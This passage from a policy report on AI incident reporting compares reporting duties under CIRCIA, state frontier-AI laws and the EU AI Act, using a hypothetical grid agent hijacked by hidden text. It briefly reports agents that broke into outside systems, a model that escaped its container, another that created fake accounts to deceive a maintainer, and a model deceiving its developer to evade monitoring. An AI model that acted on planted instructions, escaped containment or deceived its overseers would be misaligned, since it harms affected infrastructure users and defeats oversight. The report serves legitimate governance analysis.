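The immediate triggers do not require confirmed harm. This idea comes partly from international health rules, under which a country must report even a single case of smallpox. A developer might discover that its weights have been stolen but have no way of knowing what the thief does with them. If it reported the theft only after harm was confirmed, the warning would come too late to be useful. The smallpox rule is easier to apply, though, because a laboratory can confirm the disease, whereas people may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer amounted to expert help.

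The severity step also avoids the problem with averages, because one very serious harm is enough whatever the other answers are. Gomez and colleagues left out the actor's intent, arguing that responders can rarely establish it early on and that the health rules apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. The two blackouts would therefore usually get the same result. They also rejected autonomy as a separate criterion because the loss-of-control trigger already covers the cases that need escalation. That seems right, because a highly autonomous agent that does little harm and shuts down on request is not an emergency.

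The pattern step sets a time window for each kind of root cause: about 30 days for a shared technical cause, such as the same model or training data, 60 days for a similar pattern of use, and 90 days for similar behavior in different models. This step could catch the three utilities that relied on one faulty forecast and each cut off slightly too little power to trigger a report, but only if somebody saw all three cases. Gomez and colleagues think a single provider can reliably match only technical causes, and that the other patterns require a central body with data from many companies.

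For harm that may be irreversible, *D* is the share of the damage that responders cannot undo, from 0 to 1. It has a separate value for each of four stages: stopping the harmful process, regaining control, restoring the technology and restoring society. *D* can be low for the first stage and high for the second, for example if an agent has stopped causing harm but its developer has permanently lost control of it. Since nobody knows *D* at the start, the first decision uses the highest value consistent with the evidence.

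One proposed formula puts the cost of an incident at (C × N × D) + Cᵣ, where C is the baseline cost for each organization affected, N is the number of organizations, D is a multiplier and Cᵣ is the cost of reaching a new normal. For three utilities with a baseline cost of $10 million each and a Cᵣ of $1 million, the total is $7 million if D is 0.2 and $25 million if D is 0.8. An official who assumed the lower figure might send no responders, and by the time the higher figure proved correct, a response might prevent less of the damage.

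Gomez and colleagues applied the framework to ten documented incidents. Five led to escalation, two to alerts and three to no action. The 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic reported led to escalation. An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, led only to an alert, although the database contained about 1.5 million access tokens and researchers got in within three minutes. An alleged plot to use ricin in India led to no action because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

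These tests show that people can work through the questions, but not that the thresholds are correct. The researchers chose the cases themselves and acknowledge that other assessors might get different results. They also acknowledge that the five-level severity scale comes from a system for classifying incidents after they happen, when more facts are available.

Read literally, the third immediate trigger would apply to every open-weight model from the day of its release, because developers generally cannot shut down downloaded copies. The trigger would need to be limited to systems that are acting harmfully or that their developer intended to keep under control.

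A federal version could keep most of the steps but replace the question about spread between countries with one about spread between sectors or states. Under that version, the July 2026 test in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project would probably have led to an alert. The British testers could still shut the model down and the attacks failed, but other developers might have had the same weakness.

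### A threshold set before release

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes settling much of the threshold before an AI system is released to the public. Providers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument, made up of specific claims and supporting evidence, that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk to national security. For example, a provider might claim that its model cannot help a technically skilled person without cybersecurity expertise to attack critical infrastructure, and cite an experiment in which the model gave such people no advantage. An incident would be any event that weakens one of the claims.

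The provider would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency would coordinate containment if necessary and afterward could demand access to the model and its records to find the root cause. It could also order other providers with the same weakness to fix it.

Ortega illustrates the regime with a phishing attack on a power grid. A provider that has claimed its safeguards resist jailbreaks discovers that someone has used its model to prepare deceptive messages for grid employees. It notifies the agency six hours later. The agency warns the grid operator and confirms that the attack has not yet happened. Twenty days after the report, the agency starts an investigation and learns that the attacker used a new jailbreak. It then requires providers to test their models against similar inputs before release.

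This gives a much earlier warning than NCISS would, since the grid operator had suffered no impact and might not have known there was anything to report. Ortega's main precedent for early reports is nuclear power. In 2024, a utility had to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission because a backup containment structure had been out of service for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.

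The analogy is useful but incomplete, because nuclear regulators can list the safety systems whose failure matters, whereas each AI provider would write its own claims. A provider that made fewer claims would have fewer incidents to report. Ortega recognizes this and suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But broad claims bring back some of the vagueness that the proposal is meant to remove. The paper also doesn't say how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim, so it is unclear whether one skilled customer's harmless jailbreak would count as an incident, or only a jailbreak that many people could use to do damage.

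The proposal would also miss many AI incidents that federal responders may face. It covers only public deployment, so the test agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 would not have triggered it. A specialized forecasting tool that blacked out a city would not trigger it either, because the tool is not a frontier model. Ortega's design works better as an early warning system for the most dangerous models than as a general threshold for federal help.

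### Too many reports or too late a warning

In principle, a federal response is worthwhile when the chance that a report is serious, multiplied by the damage an early response would prevent, exceeds the cost of responding. Suppose that sending a team costs $200,000 and that acting early on an emergency would prevent $50 million in damage. Sending the team would be worthwhile if the chance of an emergency were above 0.4 percent, or 1 in 250. Responding to every report would therefore be worthwhile even if 99 out of 100 were false alarms.

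That calculation assumes that another team is always available. If CISA had ten teams and received 250 reports in a week, the one real emergency might have to wait. A low threshold also has less obvious drawbacks. Gomez and colleagues warn that escalating on weak evidence can cause needless disruption and reduce trust in the process. Officials who have responded to many false alarms may be slower to respond to the next report, even if the official threshold has not changed.

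A high threshold saves effort but can delay the warning until little of the harm can be prevented. Delay is most dangerous when the harm is irreversible, as with stolen model weights or a biological weapon. It matters less when an AI tool overcharges a few customers, because the company can refund them later.

The solution is probably to set a low threshold for reporting incidents to the government and a higher one for a federal response. Britain's experience suggests that this is practical. According to IT Brew, the National Cyber Security Centre received 1,957 reports of cyberattacks in its 2024 reporting year. It found that only 430 needed its support, but it could still learn from the rest.

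CISA could keep its scoring system and still make the higher threshold work better for AI. It could score the consequences alone and record the actor separately, so that a malfunction would not score lower for lacking an attacker. A short list of triggers, such as an agent that nobody can stop, could send a case to senior officials whatever its score. CISA would also need a quick way to lower a rating, because officials will hesitate to assume the worst if they cannot easily reverse the decision.

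In the second blackout, CISA would then provisionally rate the malfunction High. It could lower the rating once the dispatchers had taken control of the breakers from the AI tool and the vendor had checked whether other utilities were running the same model.

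## Which AI incidents the law requires to be reported

CISA can rate an incident only if somebody reports it, and as of December 2026 few private companies are required to report. No general federal law requires them to report AI incidents as such. Congress passed a law on cyber incidents in 2022, but its reporting requirements have not taken effect. California has required developers of the largest AI models to report certain incidents since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027.

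### A federal duty that has not started

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents to CISA, but only from dates that CISA sets in a final rule. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline to finish it. In July 2026 the agency expected to finish by September, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), which lists a shutdown at the Department of Homeland Security among the causes of delay. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that the rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still there on November 10.

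For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Many commenters on the proposed rule wanted a narrower scope and less paperwork, so the final rule may cover fewer incidents than the proposal.

The act's central term is "covered cyber incident", which the U.S. Code defines as a "substantial cyber incident experienced by a covered entity" that meets the criteria in the final rule. An event therefore has to satisfy three conditions:

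- **The victim is a covered entity.** It must belong to a critical infrastructure sector and meet the rule's own criteria. The proposed rule would cover any organization in a sector that is too big to count as a small business, and some smaller ones.
- **The event is a cyber incident.** An editorial note in the U.S. Code confirms that "incident" has its Homeland Security Act meaning here, so the phrase "without lawful authority" applies.
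- **The incident is substantial.** Congress set minimum requirements and left CISA to write the full definition.

CISA's proposed rule has four tests for a substantial incident, and meeting any one of them is enough:

1. a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of the victim's information system or network
2. a serious impact on the safety and resiliency of its operational systems and processes
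3. a disruption of its ability to do business, run industrial operations or deliver goods or services
4. unauthorized access to its systems or nonpublic information through a compromised cloud company or other outside provider, or through a supply-chain compromise

These follow the minimum requirements in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* fairly closely. Congress also told CISA to consider how novel the attacker's methods were, how many people the incident affected and how it could affect industrial control systems. A threat of disruption made to extort money does not count. For example, a criminal who emails the grid operator, claims he can poison its AI tool and demands payment has not caused a reportable incident unless a disruption follows.

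A victim must report a covered incident within 72 hours of when it "reasonably believes" the incident occurred, and CISA may not demand a report sooner. A victim that pays a ransom after a ransomware attack must report the payment within 24 hours, even if the attack was not substantial. If the grid operator recognized a covered incident at 9 a.m. on Monday and paid a ransom at noon on Tuesday, it would owe the payment report by noon on Wednesday and the incident report by 9 a.m. on Thursday, although the act lets it combine them. It would also have to preserve relevant data and send updates when it learned anything substantially new.

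### Poisoning, theft, outages and malfunctions

Assume that the final rule matches the proposal and that the grid operator is big enough to be covered.

Suppose an attacker breaks into the operator's database and alters the old weather records that its AI tool learns from. The break-in is a cyber incident, which the operator would have to report if the loss of integrity were substantial or if bad forecasts then disrupted the power supply. The operator would probably not have to report the break-in if it altered only a few records and engineers restored them the same afternoon. If the false data had come from a public website instead, it would be unclear whether an incident had occurred, so the duty to report would be doubtful even if the city lost power.

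The attacker could also poison the model at the vendor's office. The proposed test for a supply-chain compromise requires unauthorized access to the victim's own systems or information, and a poisoned model that only produces wrong forecasts does not give the attacker that access. The operator would have to report the incident under one of the other tests, most likely because it disrupted the supply of electricity.

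Poisoning can stay hidden for months, and CIRCIA's 72-hour reporting period would not start until the operator reasonably believed that a cyber incident had occurred. The same applies to any unexplained failure. In the first days after a blackout, for example, the operator may have no CIRCIA deadline if nobody knows whether the AI tool was hijacked or made a mistake.

**Model theft** would almost certainly be substantial if the thief took a frontier model's weights, because they are so valuable. It is less certain that the developer is a covered entity, because AI is not one of the 16 infrastructure sectors. A large developer probably belongs to the information technology sector, but CISA could settle the question by naming AI developers in the final rule. If the thief instead took a model that the grid operator had trained for itself, the operator would clearly be covered, but the theft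 of a demand-forecasting model might not be substantial.

**An outage at a model provider** is reportable only if an attack caused it. If hackers shut down an AI service that 40 utilities rely on for scheduling, the provider and each utility whose operations were disrupted might have to report. CISA could then receive up to 41 reports of one attack. If a faulty update caused the same outage, CISA might receive none, because there would have been no cyber incident.

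**A malfunction with no attacker** is not reportable under CIRCIA for the same reason. The proposed rule applies its first three tests "regardless of cause", but only to events that already count as cyber incidents. If the grid tool misread the weather and blacked out a city, the operator would not have to report it under CIRCIA, despite the serious impact on its operational systems and the disruption of its service. The Energy Department would learn of the blackout through its own form, an example of cause-neutral reporting.

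A break-in by an AI agent is a cyber incident for the grid operator, but whether it is substantial depends on what the agent did. If the agent only read a few technical files, the incident is probably not substantial.

In that case, CIRCIA would not require the agent's developer to report the incident to CISA, because the act applies to the organization that *experiences* it. This is a serious weakness for control incidents, because the developer may know about an intrusion that the victim has not noticed. Several organizations did not notice that Anthropic's agents had entered their systems.

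CISA's new voluntary reporting form is also written for incidents with a human culprit. According to Mascellino, the version CISA introduced on November 9 has more detailed questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. None of these categories describes an AI tool that failed by itself, and an AI agent that broke into a system during a test would fit only under hacking. CISA has not said whether it will use the form for mandatory reports.

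### What California counts as a critical safety incident

California's SB 53 determines which incidents it covers by the developer rather than the victim. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

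*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) relies heavily on the term "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

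A developer must report four types of "critical safety incident":

- **Compromised weights that lead to injury:** someone accesses, changes or copies the model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophic harm:** harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialized.
- **Loss of control that leads to injury:** the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
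- **Deception of the developer:** the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behavior in an evaluation designed to provoke such deception does not count.

Under California's SB 53, a developer doesn't have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody is hurt. Gomez and colleagues would escalate the theft of a dangerous model's weights before any harm occurred. California lawmakers evidently knew of a broader option, because the bill's whistleblower protections use a separate definition that also covers compromised weights that lead to property damage or loss, but that definition doesn't determine what developers must report.

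Catastrophic harm is the only type with a high threshold for damage. If a model gave expert help to someone who released a nerve agent and 60 people suffered serious injuries, the developer would have to report. It is less clear whether the developer would have to report an attack that could have hurt hundreds but injured only 40. On a literal reading, the harm fell below the threshold. But the definition could also be read as describing a risk, part of which had materialized.

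SB 53 requires a loss of control to be reported if it injures even one person, but it does not define "loss of control". Someone will have to decide whether the term covers an agent that ignored one instruction and caused an accident before its operator switched it off.

Deception of the developer is the only type of incident that requires no harm, so it is the closest SB 53 comes to covering control incidents and near-misses. It would probably still have missed the best-known cases of 2026. In the British test, Mythos 5 created fake accounts to deceive a software maintainer, not its developer. The OpenAI model that broke out of its container defeated a control, but public accounts describe an escape more than a deception. The exclusion for evaluations might not apply in either case, because the testers wanted to measure hacking ability, not provoke deception. A developer could also dispute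 whether the behavior showed a *materially* higher catastrophic risk.

California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident. A developer that learned its model weights had been stolen and feared an attack the next day would therefore not be bound by it if nobody had been hurt yet, though most developers would presumably call the FBI anyway.

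A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A smaller company that trained a frontier model has the same duty to report but faces no civil penalty under the act. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services does not have to review their reports.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois use California's four types of incident in almost identical words, and the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. They differ from California mainly in how quickly developers must report. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a report within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires one within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management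 agency and its attorney general. Both states keep California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. The 72-hour period in New York and Illinois starts once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so the deadlines can be more than 12 days apart. Suppose a developer has good reason on June 1 to believe that its model caused an injury, and confirms this on June 10. Its reports to New York and Illinois would be due by June 4, but it could argue that it had until June 25 to tell California. A company operating in all three states will probably work to the shortest deadline.

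New York's first version of the law was much broader. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that became law in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original covered any "safety incident", meaning known critical harm or an event suggesting that a model could cause it. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* gives examples including unauthorized access to a model's weights and a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request. Under the original definition, a developer might have had to report a weight theft before anyone was hurt, and perhaps some of the break-ins to outside systems by test agents. New York gave up this earlier warning when it adopted California's definition, in return for letting developers apply one definition in several states.

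New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited universities there. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has the same maximums, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Illinois's reporting duty starts in January 2027, a year before large developers there must publish safety frameworks and hire outside auditors. During that year, no required audit will check how well a company detects incidents.

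### Who is left out

MultiState (2025) notes that SB 53 regulates companies that develop AI models, not the "deployers" that use them. Illinois made the same choice. In *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, Shumaker writes that the duties fall on a narrow set of very large developers, but expects the law to change vendor contracts and customers' incident plans.

This leaves out the organizations most likely to see an AI incident first. Suppose the grid operator uses a frontier model to run its switching agent. The agent causes a blackout, and a patient at home dies when a ventilator stops. None of the three state laws requires the operator to report anything, even to the developer. The developer might have to report if the death followed from a loss of control, but it would first have to learn of the death. A contract could require the customer to notify the developer.

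The laws do not cover specialized AI. A forecasting tool trained on weather and electricity data is not a general-purpose model, and its developer would have used far less computing power than the threshold. If the tool caused a blackout across three states, no one would have to report it to California.

The state laws and the federal cyber rule overlap very little. The state laws cover weapons assistance, a loss of control that injures people, and a model's deception of its own developer, none of which requires an intrusion. Unlike the state laws, CIRCIA would cover stolen weights and poisoned data even if nobody was hurt.

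All three states allow a future federal law to replace their reporting rules. A state may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict on critical safety incidents and aims to address catastrophic risk. CIRCIA is a poor candidate because it concerns cyber incidents. The federal guidance on control incidents is closer in subject, but it lets each organization decide what is significant, so a state could hardly treat it as equally strict. New York would still require a copy of every federal report at the same time it is sent to the federal government.

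### The EU's "serious incident"

The EU's AI Act covers malfunctions much more directly. Under Article 3, an incident or malfunction involving an AI system is serious if it causes one of these outcomes, directly or indirectly:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
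- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU definition doesn't require an attacker and has no equivalent of "without lawful authority". It closely resembles the OECD's, but its infrastructure clause is stricter. The OECD counts any disruption of critical infrastructure, while the EU counts only those that are both serious and irreversible. The irreversibility requirement fits electricity oddly, because a three-hour blackout is serious but is reversed when the operator restores power. On a literal reading, the clause would cover a destroyed transformer that takes a year to replace and exclude most large outages. A blackout that led to a death would still qualify under the first outcome.

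The provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident to the market supervisor in the country where it occurred. The provider normally has 15 days from becoming aware of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for an infrastructure disruption. It may send an incomplete report first. If the organization using the system identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. This duty would cover the grid operator, which the American state laws leave out.

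A grid tool is high-risk only if it is meant to be a safety component in the management or operation of the electricity supply. A tool that opens breakers to protect the network probably qualifies, but one that only forecasts demand may not.

Under the AI Act's original timetable, the rules for most high-risk systems would begin to apply on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. The reporting duty applies only to systems that are legally high-risk, so under the proposed timetable the vendor of a grid tool would not have to report incidents before the end of 2027.

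Separate rules for the largest general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025. Providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The EU presumes such a risk above 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. A voluntary code of practice gives providers a way to comply. It adds a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which include a model copying its own weights out and the theft of a model's weights, even if the theft has not yet injured anyone.

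A few examples show the differences most clearly. The answers below are interpretations, and the CIRCIA column assumes the proposed rule takes effect unchanged.

| Event | CIRCIA | State frontier laws | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a frontier model's weights and nobody is hurt | Yes, if the developer is covered | No | Under the voluntary code |
| A frontier model gives expert help with a chemical attack that seriously injures 60 people | No | Yes | Yes |
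| A frontier model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, without causing harm | Probably not | Yes, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Probably not |
| A specialized grid safety tool malfunctions, and one person dies in the blackout | No | No | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply |

No US law in the table covers the last case, the one most like the failures that worried the Trump administration in its AI Action Plan.

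### Proposals in Congress

In May 2024, Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill that defined security and safety incidents separately. An "AI security incident" was an event that made it easier for an outsider to extract information about an AI system's behavior or characteristics, or to manipulate the system and so undermine the confidentiality, integrity or availability of that system or an adjacent one. An "AI safety incident" was an event that raised the risk of physical or psychological harm, or of danger to life, health, property or the environment.

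Both definitions depended on an increase in risk, so they could have covered a newly discovered flaw that nobody had exploited, which blurs the line between an incident and a vulnerability. Both could also apply to the same event. For example, hidden text that hijacks an AI agent managing a power grid both manipulates the system and endangers people. This overlap would have caused little trouble because reporting to the bill's public database would have been voluntary. A legal duty to report, backed by fines, would have been much harder to enforce with definitions this vague. The bill expired without a vote when that Congress ended in January 2025.

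Three broader proposals were before Congress in early December 2026, and none is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator for frontier AI in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
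- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

The liability proposal bears most directly on control incidents. If a developer had to pay for the damage when its agent broke into a stranger's network, it would have a reason to prevent intrusions, but also a reason to keep quiet about any the victim had not noticed. The law would therefore need to pair liability with a duty to report. Embedded evaluators might help, since they could learn of an incident without waiting for the company to disclose it. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months.

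None of the three would override stronger state laws, so developers would probably have to keep reporting to the states as well. That conflicts with the Trump administration's preference for a single federal law over what Wiley calls a "fragmented patchwork" of state laws.

### The reporting duties side by side

| Law and status | Trigger | Who reports | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
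| FISMA and CISA's guidelines (in force) | An incident that may have compromised confidentiality, integrity or availability | Federal civilian agencies | CISA | 1 hour |
| CIRCIA, cyber incidents (final rule under White House review in November 2026) | A substantial cyber incident | Covered infrastructure organizations that are victims | CISA | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| CIRCIA, ransoms (same status) | A ransom payment after a ransomware attack | Covered organizations that pay | CISA | 24 hours from payment |
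| California SB 53 (in force) | A critical safety incident | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | A critical safety incident | Frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 1, 2027) | A critical safety incident | Frontier developers | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
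| All three state laws | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Frontier developers | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (originally from August 2026; postponement proposed to 2027 and 2028) | A serious incident | Providers; users must inform the provider and authorities immediately | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure |
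| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models (applies since August 2025) | A serious incident | Providers of models with systemic risk | AI Office | Without undue delay |

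## Sharing incident information between agencies

An incident report usually reaches one office first, and other agencies can act on it only if that office shares it. In the earlier example, a utility's AI agent opens a breaker after reading hidden text in a contractor's report. On Monday afternoon, the utility voluntarily tells CISA that 2,000 customers lost power for an hour and that it does not know the cause. Its engineers do not find the hidden text until Thursday.

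At least five agencies could use the report, each for its own reasons:

| Agency | What it could do | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | Help the utility and warn others | Is a system's security in danger? |
| FBI | Look for a culprit | Did somebody commit a crime? |
| NSA | Check foreign intelligence for the same technique | Could a foreign state be involved? |
| NIST | Improve its guidance on AI agents | Did the agent act without instructions? |
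| Energy Department | Track the effect on the grid | How much power was lost, and where? |

On Monday the utility can answer only the last of these questions. If CISA logged the event as a probable malfunction and the FBI accepted only suspected crimes, the report might stay at CISA until Thursday. The attacker would have three days to delete evidence or plant the same text elsewhere. Under Directive 41, the first agency to learn of a cyber incident is supposed to alert the others, but an agency that thinks it is dealing with a faulty product has no reason to do so.

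If CISA forwarded every incident, it would overwhelm FBI agents with reports of software faults. A workable rule might be for CISA to forward any seriously harmful AI action of unknown cause, and for the other agencies to drop the case if the cause turns out to be ordinary. The agencies would have to agree on when to notify each other, which is easier than agreeing on what the event was.

### What the 2015 Act protects

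Before the utility sends any logs, its lawyers will ask whether the company could be sued for sharing them and whether the logs could be published. The main federal law on this is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, usually called "CISA 2015", which is easy to confuse with the agency CISA. Senator Gary Peters has accused a colleague of confusing the two, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

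The 2015 Act protects two kinds of information. One is a **cyber threat indicator**, which the U.S. Code defines as information necessary to describe or identify any of several things. They include:

- malicious reconnaissance, such as probing a network for weaknesses
- a security vulnerability, including odd activity that appears to indicate one
- a method of exploiting a vulnerability or defeating a security control
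- a method of getting a legitimate user to help with this unwittingly
- an attacker's remote control of a compromised system
- the actual or potential harm caused by an incident

The other is a **defensive measure**, which detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or vulnerability. A filter that removes hidden text from contractors' reports would be one.

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) summarizes the Act's protections. A company that shares either kind of information for a cybersecurity purpose, and follows the Act's requirements, does not waive legal privilege or lose its rights in proprietary material. The information is exempt from federal and state freedom of information laws, and regulators cannot use it for enforcement. The Act also gives companies antitrust protection, so competing utilities can share information with each other. Protection from lawsuits applies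 to information that companies share with the government through a process run by the Department of Homeland Security, so a utility that sent its logs only to a contact at the FBI might not be protected.

These protections cover the qualifying information in a report, not necessarily the whole report. The hidden text and an explanation of how it fooled the agent would clearly qualify. CISA confirms that AI-related information has no special status, so the Act covers it only if it is an indicator or a defensive measure.

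A report of a malfunction may therefore receive no protection under the Act. If the agent had misread the weather, there would be no attacker, no security vulnerability and no defeated control. The clause on harm would not cover the report either, because it refers to an "incident", which in the Homeland Security Act means something done without lawful authority. A regulator could then use the report against the utility, and a customer's lawyer might try to obtain it. Other laws might still keep trade secrets in the report from becoming public.

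**Uninstructed actions** are harder to classify. If an agent finds a way around an approval step, a description of how it did so is arguably "a method of defeating a security control", whether or not a person ever used it. A lawyer could object that the approval step was meant to prevent bad switching decisions and had nothing to do with security. If the agent entered another company's network, that company could share the signs of intrusion as it would for any other break-in. But if the agent only bought electricity without approval, the report would contain nothing that looks like an indicator. A developer could therefore lack protection for the kind of notification that the October guidance on AI agents encourages.

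The clause on odd activity is useful on the first day. On Monday the utility could reasonably say that the agent's behavior appeared to indicate a vulnerability, and the report might qualify even if the cause turned out to be benign. Nobody seems to have tested this reading on an AI failure, so a cautious lawyer might still advise waiting until Thursday.

The Act was in force on December 8, 2026, but was due to expire on December 11. House leaders introduced a spending bill on December 8 that would fund the government through March 19 and extend the Act, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026). The Act has already lapsed twice, from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and from January 31 to February 3, 2026, according to *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026). Companies may still share information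 during a lapse, but the Act's protections do not cover what they share during that time.

Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's Homeland Security Committee, has blocked a long renewal of the Act over an unrelated issue. He wants any such renewal to also bar officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multiyear renewal, and 35 industry groups have asked Congress to extend the Act through 2035. The chances of a long renewal should improve in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Matishak expects Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored a 10-year extension, to take over the committee.

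### Matching one report with another

Once CISA has the utility's report, its analysts can look for related ones. Suppose a second utility reported a strange switching order last week, and an AI provider has just reported finding the hidden text in its own records. If the three reports are filed under "AI malfunction", "operator error" and "prompt injection", an analyst who searches by category will not connect them.

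The playbook's checklist for voluntary reports should make this easier. It has nine groups of questions, covering the event, how someone detected it, the vulnerabilities, the AI systems involved, the people affected, the wider impact, the repairs, the attacker and technical evidence. Several items are well suited to AI:

- the model's name, version, source and stage of development
- any agents, AI assistants or outside platforms in use
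- the external systems that the model may have been able to reach
- the hostile prompt, together with the response that shows it worked

Anyone can email the checklist to CISA, even with incomplete answers. It also covers whether the information is firsthand and how confident the sender is, but the only options for confidence are that the activity is confirmed as malicious or that it is unconfirmed and suspicious. The sender cannot record that engineers investigated and found no attacker. This gap follows from the playbook's exclusion of AI safety, but it is a missed opportunity, because the model's name and version would be just as helpful for tracing a fault as for tracing an attack.

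CISA revised its general online reporting form in November 2026 for much the same purpose. It removed duplicate questions and added more specific ones so that analysts could compare reports, find campaigns and warn other potential targets (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). CISA estimates that a report takes 30 minutes, including time to gather the information. People who sign in can save a draft, track the report and follow up with the agency, which would help a utility that learns the cause of an incident three days later.

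The new form uses terms from MITRE's ATT&CK database, and the playbook's checklist calls for both ATT&CK and its companion for AI, ATLAS. Each technique in ATT&CK has a code, such as T1566 for phishing, that stays the same whatever the victim calls the technique. ATLAS has codes for attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injection and poisoned training data. If the utility and the AI provider both used the ATLAS code for prompt injection, an analyst could find both reports with one search.

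But the utility could not choose that code before Thursday. Both catalogs also describe an adversary's actions, so neither has a code for a tool that misreads the weather. Agencies would need a separate vocabulary for failures, and CSET's mechanisms of harm might be a reasonable start.

### Counting incidents and warning others

Suppose the hidden text reaches agents at three utilities. Each utility tells CISA and the Energy Department, one of them also calls the FBI, and the AI provider sends CISA a separate report. CISA has four reports, the Energy Department has three and the FBI has one. A member of Congress who added these up would get eight incidents. The public would have noticed three blackouts, and the FBI might be looking for one attacker. These numbers are all defensible, but they measure different things, and nobody could use them to tell whether attacks were increasing.

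The electricity industry has for years reported cyber incidents under more than one definition. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a consultant's analysis, notes that NERC's cyber reporting standard produced 16 reports in its first four years, none of which met the standard's definition of a "Reportable Cyber Security Incident". The Energy Department's form has a different threshold, and an earlier gap between reports to the department and reports to NERC was part of the record behind a federal order on cyber incident reporting. Someone who saw only NERC's figures could conclude that the grid had no serious cyber incidents, but the figures partly reflect a narrow definition.

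Warnings are most immediately useful to other companies. CISA combines the information it receives, checks it, removes identifying details and adds context. It may then share the result with industry, other agencies and foreign partners, within the limits of the Traffic Light Protocol, which uses color labels to show how widely recipients may share information. CISA can also directly notify organizations it thinks are victims.

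A mislabeled warning could lead its recipients to respond in the wrong way. If CISA warned of a malfunction, other utilities might ask their vendor for an earlier version of the model, which would probably not help. If CISA, the FBI and the Energy Department each issued a warning under a different name, a small utility might not realize that all three concerned the same document. A safer warning would first describe the behavior, for example that AI agents have opened breakers after reading contractors' reports, and add the category once somebody has confirmed it.

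### A minimum set of shared fields

Agencies could keep their own definitions of an incident if every report contained the same few facts. The ten fields below would probably be enough. The playbook's checklist already includes many of them in some form.

| Field | The hijacked agent, as of Thursday |
|---|---|
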